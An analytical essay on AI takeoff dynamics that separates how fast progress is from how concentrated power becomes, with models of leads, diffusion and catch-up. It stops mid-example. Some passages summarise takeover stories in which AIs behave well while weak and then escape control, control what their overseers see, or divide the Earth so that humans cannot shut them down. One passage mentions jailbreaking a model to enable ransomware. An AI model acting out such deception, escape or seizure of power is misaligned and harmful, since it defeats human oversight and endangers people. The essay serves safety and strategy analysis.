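# Fast multipolar and slow unipolar AI takeoff: separating the speed of progress from its concentration

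## What do takeoff speed and concentration mean, and why are they usually paired?

An AI takeoff is the period between AI that can do most AI research and AI far more capable than the best humans. The driver would be recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. People who worry about this period ask how long it would last, because that determines how much time anyone would have to notice a problem and respond. They also ask whether the new capability would belong to one company, government or AI system that nobody could resist, or to several that keep each other in check.

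Much of the literature assumes that a fast takeoff leaves one actor dominant and a slow one leaves many actors in rough balance. That may be right, but it is a guess about how technology and competition behave. Several labs could go through a takeoff in months while staying nearly level, or one actor could pull steadily ahead over years without any sudden jump. Some dangers depend on the speed of takeoff and others on the number of contenders, so an argument that doesn't separate the two can attribute a danger to the wrong one.

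### How fast is fast?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists his three categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses economic growth instead. It defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within four years at some point before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while at a more typical 3 percent, doubling takes 23 years. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would therefore bring the fastest growth the world economy has ever seen.

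The two definitions can disagree about the same future, because Christiano's concerns the order of events and sets no overall length. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and points out that AI can advance gradually for a long time before total output shows much effect. In a made-up example, the AI-driven part starts at 1 percent of output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows 3 percent a year. After a little over two years, total output is up by only about 40 percent, and its first one-year doubling begins. No four-year doubling came first, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI's growth rate never changed. If the AI-driven part triples each year instead, a four-year doubling does come first, and the takeoff is slow by the same test.

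In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast view, responds to Christiano's essay passage by passage. Christiano had argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous because, he said, the impact comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence but later relative to the present. He also did not recognise the essay's picture of the fast view, in which annual growth leaps from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent until AI abruptly killed everyone. He was willing to say that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

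The word "slow" causes much of the confusion. People use it for progress without sudden jumps, but smooth progress can still be quick. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less time than a "fast" one, since developers can use each generation of AI to help build the next. Christiano's slogan, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo heard it, was that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". A commenter on the LessWrong post calculated that 150 years of Industrial Revolution, sped up a hundredfold, would take a year and a half. At tenfold, it would take 15 years. Another commenter complained that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to specify a start, an end and a length.

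From here on, a takeoff starts with AI that can do most AI research and ends with AI far beyond the best humans. A *fast* takeoff takes months to about a year. A *slow* one takes several years or longer and has no sudden jump, though it may still be very quick by historical standards. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers nearly the same period but defines its endpoints more precisely. The period starts with an AI that can replace a lab's entire coding staff and ends with superintelligence, which the project defines as AI whose margin over the best humans is twice the best humans' margin over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

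In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters behind that model, gave a median of two years for this takeoff and roughly a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. A two-year takeoff is neither fast nor slow by the definitions above, so arguments about either case apply to it only partly.

### Who counts as one actor?

An outcome is *unipolar* if one actor is so far ahead that the others together cannot check it. It is *multipolar* if several actors are close enough in capability to check one another. Bostrom calls an overwhelming lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor could hold such an advantage without using it. If it did use it, it might set up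 what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making body for the whole world that can solve any major coordination problem.

Whether a world is unipolar or multipolar depends on what one counts. Suppose three American labs are level with each other and far ahead of every lab elsewhere. The world is then multipolar if one counts labs, but it looks unipolar if one counts countries. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues at the level of countries that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore win. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, so in their sense a single lab could produce a multipolar world by losing control of two rival AI systems.

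The opposite mistake is to conclude that one actor has won because one AI model is running everywhere. Katja Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together outdo the rest of humanity and still not form a strategic unit, because different parties would control them. In other cases, it is hard to say how many AIs there are. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Lifland co-wrote, ends up with American and Chinese interests combined in one jointly designed AI, which pursues a mix of the goals of the two sides' AIs. Lifland conceded to AXRP that this is technically one AI and perhaps functions as two.

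The levels also affect each other. If a government picks a favourite among companies with similar AI capabilities and uses that company's AI for everything, Lifland thinks the favourite could probably crush its competitors. A close race among labs may therefore be decided at another level, so a claim about polarity needs to specify whether the actors are labs, states or AI systems.

### What could go wrong

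Speed and concentration affect several sources of catastrophe, and not all in the same direction. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. *Misuse* is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely downloadable model, and criminals then use the uncensored versions to flood retailers and town governments with ransomware. *Accidents* are serious failures that no person or AI intended. *Structural risk* comes from how actors compete and respond to each other, without any one failure or ill intent, as when every lab shortens its testing because the others have. *Seizure of power by people* means a small group using AI to take or keep control that nobody else can contest. An AI that does exactly what its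 owners ask removes the danger of misalignment but may increase the danger of such a seizure.

### Why do speed and concentration go together?

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson and argued for a local takeoff, in which one AI improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and soon outstrips the world's ability to control it. Hanson has since become known as the first advocate of "slow" takeoff, although their dispute was about concentration. He thought machine intelligence could make the economy double in months. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes him explaining that he never disputed faster growth, only that one AI system would outgrow the entire rest of the world.

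Bostrom links takeoff speed to concentration through the gap between the leading project and the next one. A large enough gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and a faster takeoff makes the gap larger. A project with a six-month lead would finish a six-month takeoff just as the follower began, but in a ten-year takeoff the same lead would be only a twentieth of the way. Bostrom also considered other factors that widen or narrow the gap. Katja Grace's summary lists several, including how readily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the leader or take its winnings.

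In a guest contribution to the same guide, Christiano replied that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it normally gains more by selling the method than by keeping it secret. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion effort, still only a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He saw little reason to expect AI to spread differently from other technologies without an abrupt jump on that scale.

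A reader objected that an actor could dominate the world without outproducing it, by overpowering the main armies or stealing faster than others can build. Christiano answered that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to successfully rob everyone else. I don't think either argument is decisive, but the exchange shows that inferring "no dominant actor" from "no jump" depends on assumptions about theft, force and the behaviour of states, which have little to do with how quickly AI improves.

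The pairing became widely accepted anyway. The Global Priorities Project expected slow takeoffs to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term. By 2019 the view was familiar enough that *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) opened by paraphrasing the argument that jumps are rare, progress will be continuous, and coalitions will offset any frontrunner's edge. Kokotajlo then disputed the conclusion, arguing that a leader who hoards discoveries can keep pulling ahead of rivals without any jump. Christiano held the gradual view less firmly than his followers did, and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

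In at least one model the length of the takeoff drops out completely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a first AI that wants to disable a second. The first can strike once it has gone through its takeoff (T) and prepared an attack (A). The second starts later by some lag (L), goes through its own takeoff and prepares a defence (D). The first wins if

T + A < L + T + D,

and since T stands on both sides, all that matters is whether A is less than L + D. With a lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, the first AI wins whether takeoff lasted a week or a decade. The cancellation only works if both AIs take off at the same pace and if the other three times stay put when progress speeds up. A defender of the pairing would deny the second condition.

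Sometimes the pairing comes from a definition rather than an argument. A table on Issa Rice's wiki has one column for a discontinuity in AI development and another for a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky is listed as yes on both, Christiano and Hanson as no on both, and Kokotajlo as no on the first and yes on the second. Nobody is listed as expecting a discontinuity without a decisive strategic advantage. But the table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much better AI than the rest of the world combined, which excludes several labs leaping ahead together.

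### The four combinations

Earlier work has already separated the two questions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* asks how fast the economy will grow after human-level AI and, separately, whether many comparably powerful systems will share the capability. CFG builds its scenarios on two variables, fast or gradual and centralised or decentralised. By "gradual", however, CFG means that progress plateaus and leaves narrower tools, which is much less progress than a slow takeoff involves.

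Seven well-known stories of AI takeover fit into such a grid. In the table, the actors are AI systems, and "fast" means a sudden jump in capability. The bold cells are exceptions to the usual pairing.

| | One AI system far ahead | Several AI systems close together |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Brain-in-a-box | **Flash Economy** |
| Slow | **Soft takeoff with a decisive advantage** | What failure looks like, parts 1 and 2; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web |

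The stories also differ in how the AI goes wrong. In *outer* misalignment, the training objective rewards the wrong thing. In *inner* misalignment, the system learns a goal other than the one in its training objective.

- Brain-in-a-box, the classic story from Bostrom's book: one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over. It has an outer and an inner version.
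- Flash Economy, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch: several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world between them (outer).
- What failure looks like, part 1, by Christiano: AIs chase measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes, and human influence drains away (outer).
- Another (outer) alignment failure story, also by Christiano: AIs trained to make things look good end up controlling what their overseers see (outer).
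- Production Web, by Critch: AIs that maximise output use up the water and air that people need (outer).
- What failure looks like, part 2, by Christiano: AIs acquire unrelated goals, behave well while they are weak, and escape control during a war or some other crisis (inner).
- Soft takeoff with a decisive advantage, by Kokotajlo: one AI gradually outgrows its competitors until it can defeat all opposition (outer or inner).

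Five of the seven stories follow the usual pairing, and four of those fall in the same cell. This tally covers only what people have written, so it doesn't show what is likely. All seven stories are about misaligned AI, so they leave out cases where people misuse an AI system or seize power with one that obeys them. Counting labs instead of AI systems adds other examples. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a rewrite of *AI 2027*, the leading company enters 2027 with two strong competitors only one month behind, so its fast takeoff counts as multipolar.

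## Does faster progress by itself give the leader a bigger advantage?

Bostrom's argument that a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects depends on how long the leader's head start is. If takeoff lasts three months, a leader with a six-month head start finishes before its rival begins, but a leader with a two-week head start still has about eleven weeks to go when its rival begins. Predicting the outcome therefore requires an estimate of the lead as well as the speed of takeoff.

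In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated the typical lag between competing projects from six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The slower country lagged by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, and 60 on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The lag was about four months for satellites, four for intercontinental missiles, and one for human spaceflight. Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, and that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time.

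His fast takeoffs, however, last hours, days or weeks. Three of the same six followers would have started before the leader finished a six-month takeoff, but only the spaceflight follower would have started before the end of a three-month one. Six cases are also very few, and in many of them spies and published information helped the follower.

Even when two projects' takeoffs overlap, the leader can end up far ahead. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff in which an AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, where it starts to contribute most of the work of improving itself, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front reaches the top and starts down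 the other side.

An economist's model of takeoff suggests how sharply progress might accelerate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) measures capability on an index from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and about 15 of those are spent reaching 0.5. Suppose a follower takes the same path six months behind. When the leader is at 0, the follower is 0.06 behind. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is only at about 0.29, so the capability gap has grown about twelvefold while the time lag has stayed at six months.

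### Two ways to measure a lead

That example involves two kinds of lead. The *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. People often call both the "lead", which causes little confusion while progress is steady but a lot once it speeds up.

If capability doubles every T months and the time lead is L months, the leader is L/T doublings ahead, which makes it

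2^(L/T)

times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lead stays at six, the leader is 64 times as capable. But methods, models and know-how also spread from one developer to another, a process called diffusion. If diffusion stops the leader from ever being more than twice as capable, the time lead shrinks from six months to one.

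| Doubling time | Leader's advantage if the time lead stays at six months | Time lead if the leader stays twice as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 3 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 1 month |

Which column applies depends on why progress speeds up. Suppose that once a lab's AI passes a certain threshold, it takes over the research and its capability starts doubling every month. The leader passes the threshold first. At that point its rival is half as capable and still doubling every six months, so it reaches the threshold six months later. By then the leader has doubled six times and is 64 times as capable as the rival. Now suppose that the speed-up comes from something both labs get on the same day, such as a published method or a new kind of chip. Both start doubling every month at once, so the leader remains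 twice as capable and its time lead drops from six months to one.

How large an advantage a ratio of 64 represents depends on the unit. AI researchers often use *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that each jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. On that scale, 64 times is about three-fifths of a jump. They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of about three, or a sixth of a jump. If progress were ten times as fast and the lead were still six months, it would amount to a factor of 100,000, or one and two-thirds jumps. If the factor stayed at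 three instead, the lead would last about 18 days.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued from military history that an AI project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier, as with Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. If AI progress was 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, as Christiano's slogan had it, he reasoned that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be as good as a 30-year lead was then. Leads of about that length are common in technology. He put the chance at 30 percent or more that some AI project would gain the ability to take over the world even in such a soft takeoff.

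Christiano points out that a small group does research more slowly than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered this objection with a toy model in which each project can use every public discovery plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets can use the most discoveries, so it makes new ones slightly faster than any single rival, and its lead in secrets grows. In this model, the lead grows even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

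The leader still has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. He also didn't expect much more pressure to sell discoveries for quick revenue, since AI companies already go a long time without a profit. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than an AI project does.

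The size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on how much faster progress becomes. In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months midway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they are worth 5 to 50 years. They pass his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then. The leader in the historical comparison is also 30 years ahead in everything, from steel to logistics, whereas an AI lab is ahead in software. One of his readers remarked that a software advantage has to turn into some other kind of capability before it becomes a strategic threat.

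Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a one-year lead requires ten times as many hoarded ideas.

His revised model makes each project's rate of discovery proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader has 200 and the follower 100, and both totals double each year. After three years they have 1,600 and 800. The leader's margin has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared this to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them increases, but they still reach the highway three seconds apart.

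He then supposed that the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public discoveries. In this case, most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

Faster progress can greatly shorten the leader's lead in time, even as its lead in ideas grows. In a made-up example, the leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own. The follower gains the same 90 and finds 9 more. The leader is 100 ideas ahead, which is about a year of the follower's progress. Then everything becomes ten times as fast. A year later the leader is 110 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 990 ideas a year and can cover that gap in about six weeks. To keep its one-year lead, the leader would have needed to be 990 ideas ahead.

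Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead during a soft takeoff, almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He recommended that LessWrong leave his original post out of its review of 2019.

The correction doesn't rule out a dominant leader. Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader also asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". On that view, the leader in the made-up example is no worse off, since it has 110 secrets where it used to have 100. The toy model doesn't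 show whether 110 secrets still count for as much when both sides learn a thousand things a year.

### Does copying speed up as much as research?

Another reader objected that AI may not speed everything up equally. It could abruptly accelerate some kinds of technical progress while the rest of society takes longer to adapt. Leaks, theft and spying depend largely on people and their relationships, so they might stay near their old pace. If so, a leader could hoard more and more ideas because it discovers them faster than they leak out or are stolen.

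Kokotajlo agreed that this was roughly the intuition behind his 2019 post. He was sure it would play some part, but not sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of time leads. He said only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in past accelerations.

The earlier formula makes the disagreement exact. Let research become s times as fast and diffusion d times as fast. The doubling time falls from T to T/s. If diffusion determines how far behind the follower stays, the time lead falls from L to L/d. The leader is then

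2^((L/T) × (s/d))

times as capable as the follower. Take a six-month lead, a six-month doubling time and a sixfold acceleration of research. If diffusion doesn't speed up, the leader's advantage rises from 2 to 64. If diffusion becomes twice as fast, the advantage is 8, and if it becomes three times as fast, 4. Only when diffusion also speeds up sixfold does the advantage stay at 2. Faster progress by itself, with everything else keeping step, changes nothing about who could dominate whom. The leader gains when research speeds up more than copying does.

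Some copying happens at a human pace, as when an engineer changes jobs and has to give notice, move and explain things to new colleagues. Other copying might take very little time, though Bostrom wrote that a rival could need many months to switch to a better approach even if it watched the leader closely. A reader in Katja Grace's guide to Bostrom's book asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, or that its computers might not suit the code. AI could plausibly shorten both delays.

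Stealing a finished model can wipe out a lead of any length in a day, but the thief falls behind again sooner when progress is fast. Suppose a follower does no research and steals the leader's newest model every six months. Just before each theft, it is half as capable as the leader if capability doubles every six months, and a sixty-fourth as capable if capability doubles monthly. To stay equally close when research is faster, it would have to steal more often.

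Diffusion may also weaken as the leader pulls further ahead. Bostrom compared this to a cyclist who falls too far back and loses the shelter of the riders in front. A follower may not understand the newest methods, or may lack the systems they run on. A sufficiently dominant leader could also prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals. Bostrom added that an AI project run by AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe.

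### What happens when the leader stops

When a leader halts, its follower soon has less and less to copy, so a halt is a clean test of how much the follower depends on copying. Gan calculates how long the follower then takes to catch up. His leader and follower are countries, but the algebra would be the same for labs.

Let G be the capability gap and a the follower's own research speed. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, so the follower advances at a speed of a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

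dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time,

ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the follower's gain from diffusion divided by its own research speed at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower has been getting four units of progress from the leader for every unit it produces itself.

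Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace covered ground at a speed of a + δG₀. Its distance behind the leader in time was therefore G₀/(a + δG₀), which is the time lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the time lead leaves an expression in u alone:

catch-up time ÷ time lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

When u is close to zero, the ratio is close to 1. A follower that copies nothing doesn't slow down when the leader stops, so it closes a six-month lead in six months. The more the follower has relied on copying, the longer it takes to catch up.

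Gan's main case combines a six-month lead with a 12-month catch-up time. Because the catch-up time is twice the lead, u must be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies roughly 80 percent of the follower's progress at the halt. Under the constant-speed formula, diffusion then closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. After six months nearly a third of the gap is left, and closing it takes another six months. By the end the follower moves at only a fifth of its original speed, because all its progress comes from its own research.

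These inputs are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and the estimate is quite sensitive to these inputs. A four-month lead implies 94 percent, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

Gan's fuller calibration replaces constant research speed with research that becomes more productive as AI improves and computing power that doubles every six months. With the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. These results are close to those of the simple formula.

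The larger difference appears if both sides pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly restarts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. One that restarts after a year needs 8.61 months, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.74 months. The capability gap is the same in all three cases, but the leader's advantage in time falls by about half over the two years because the follower can put more computing power into its research.

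The source of the follower's progress matters just as much. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing, it closes a six-month lead 4.4 months after the leader pauses. So a leader that pauses with a six-month lead can have a year before the follower catches up, or a little over four months.

Gan's equations also apply to a leader that keeps going. At a steady speed ν, at least as fast as the follower's own research, the gap settles at

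(ν − a)/δ.

Dividing the gap by ν gives a time lead of (1 − a/ν)/δ. If research becomes ten times as fast on both sides and diffusion doesn't speed up, the gap grows tenfold and the time lead doesn't change. If diffusion also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at its original size and the time lead falls to a tenth. The time lead depends on s and d in the same way as before, but this derivation includes an explicit account of how the follower catches up.

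Gan's calibration assumes that δ stays at 10.6 percent a month however fast research becomes, which fits the view that copying will lag behind. But Gan's diffusion brings in more progress as the gap widens, so a follower keeps benefiting from the leader's work however far back it is. Bostrom's cyclist, in contrast, loses the leader's shelter after falling too far behind. If Bostrom is right, a follower that fell far enough behind would have little beyond its own research, and the gap might never settle.

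### Why speed and concentration may still go together

Even if speed alone gives the leader no extra advantage, fast takeoffs may tend to involve fewer parties. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. The loops differ in how quickly they run and in who has to take part.

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller improvements to an existing one take much less.
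- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of chips, which takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. A new factory takes years.

If software improvements alone can sustain rapid progress, a takeoff could happen within months on existing chips, and whoever already owns the chips and the best algorithms would control it. If progress also depends on better chips, the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines gain influence, and these are spread across Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. If it depends on building many more factories, then mining, construction and energy matter too, and Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to play a larger part. Relying on physical production slows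 a takeoff and means the leader needs cooperation from more parties.

The comparison is between worlds in which software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating and worlds in which it isn't. Within either world, better chips would only make progress faster. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 percent chance that the software loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration without the other two, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to produce more than one doubling of output. Their central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could easily be too weak. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent with chip technology included, and 90 percent with all three loops.

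How concentrated power becomes also depends on how much software can improve. Davidson and colleagues expect one country or even one company to dominate only if the software explosion is large enough for the frontrunner to pull very far ahead. They estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it hits physical limits, roughly equal to four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A leader that reaches those limits, much like Gan's halted leader, has to use its advantage or move on to better chips and more factories before others reach the same limits.

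A slow takeoff driven by factories could still end with one dominant country if its industry grew fastest, and researchers at the think tank RAND have modelled this kind of economic feedback. A takeoff driven by software may concentrate power in one country without concentrating it in one lab. Most AI chips and most leading developers are in the United States. If several of these developers have enough chips and similar algorithms, each could start its own feedback loop at about the same time.

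## How could several labs go through a fast takeoff side by side?

Several labs can go through a fast takeoff together only if their research speeds up at about the same time and each lab's gains reach the others before those gains grow into a lead. The best-known story of a shared fast takeoff is the Flash Economy, from Critch's 2021 post about catastrophes that no single actor causes, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Its contenders are AI systems rather than labs.

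### The Flash Economy

On day 1, a fictional company launches a digital currency. To get people to use it, the company gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use this software to build autonomous organisations, which are programs that look for profitable deals, arrange them by email and keep a cut. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. The goal of each is roughly to maximise production and exchange in its own industry.

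The organisations earn more money by bargaining better, so they buy computing power and experiment with new methods. By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably, and many run their own AI research programmes. One organisation sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true information that nudges companies into making deals. When this works, others copy it. By day 150 the organisations have deals with almost every major company, and within six months they are building mines and well-defended factories.

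People have little reason to object, because goods are becoming cheap or free. One organisation is building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year. Early in the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the others, but to avoid conflict the three agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. By the time people realise that this economy isn't working for their long-term survival, they depend on it for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The factories gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer live.

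At first the organisations stay close because they all start from the same free software and copy each other's tricks. By the end, only the agreement keeps them level. In the story, each factory builds five more a day, so the number of factories grows sixfold daily. If the leader's factories each built six a day instead, after ten days it would have 4.7 times as many as a rival that started level. That leader might prefer to stall for ten days and then refuse to share. It would have reason to settle early if war would ruin even the winner, or if a fortified sector were much easier to defend than to capture. Critch says only that the three organisations want to avoid conflict.

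### What would keep labs level?

Real labs can stay close to each other in capability because they buy chips from the same suppliers, read the same papers, hire each other's staff, learn from each other's released models, and train their own models in similar ways. The evidence is stronger for some of these channels than for others.

A new chip can speed up every lab only if there are enough chips for all of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. In a shortage, the labs with the most money or the earliest orders can take a larger share, so a common supplier may widen the gap between labs. A lab's share matters because computing power explains most of what the best models can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released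 between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the computing power used in training.

The same study found that techniques that spread through the whole field made a given amount of computing power about 7.5 times as effective over the period. Some companies also had private advantages, and among smaller models the most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others did. But the computing power behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold, far more than either kind of improvement. This suggests that secret methods did little to separate the leaders, and that labs with similar numbers of chips could stay close without knowing each other's secrets. That could change once AI does most of the research, since a lab might then discover methods much faster than it publishes them.

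There is less evidence on staff moves. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but it's hard to say how much of a lab's skill comes from ideas and how much from having run thousands of its own experiments. As Bostrom pointed out, AI systems that do research wouldn't leave for a competitor, so staff moves should spread less knowledge between labs as these systems replace human researchers.

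Labs can also learn from a rival's model by asking it many questions and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude on an industrial scale. All the major companies now forbid using their models to train competing ones. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to learn how it works.

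These cases show that rivals try hard to copy, but they don't show how much copying helps. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that imitation works badly for long tasks, because the copy learns the original model's answers but not how to recover from mistakes. AI research consists largely of long tasks. A lab can also keep its newest model private so that rivals can't query it.

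Similar training may produce similar models even without copying. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that eight separately developed models fell within 2.9 percentage points of each other on a measure of how people perceived their responses. The paper suggests that shared training methods gave them the same limitations. Their scores on automated tests still differed, so this is weak evidence that the models were equally capable.

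*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence of catching up. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, to measure how much developers improved with each release in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A developer gained about 4.8 more points at its next release for each additional 10 points it trailed its best rival in a category. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

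This convergence may not hold in a takeoff, however. Raman and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when such competition leads to equal performance. In the model, labs become equal only if the leader gets diminishing returns from further investment while a trailing lab can still improve at a rate that depends on how far behind it is. Recursive self-improvement could reverse this by making the most capable lab improve fastest.

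### When one lab's progress feeds another's

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how labs could speed each other up. Suppose a lab finds a small improvement to its AI. The better AI makes the lab's later research more productive, but the easy discoveries are gone, so research also gets harder. Burtsev compares the two effects with a *reproduction number*:

R = g/σ.

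Here g is the research gain that the AI returns to the lab, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Only gains that pass testing and go into the next system count towards g, so an idea that nobody has time to test adds nothing. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

More researchers or chips can make progress faster without changing R. A lab can therefore advance quickly while R is below 1, or slowly while R is above 1.

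With several labs, one lab's improvement can also help the others. Burtsev puts all these effects into a matrix, a grid of numbers in which each row is a lab that receives help and each column is a lab that provides it. The diagonal contains each lab's own reproduction number. The numbers off the diagonal measure what passes between labs. Suppose three labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and 0.2 passes between every pair:

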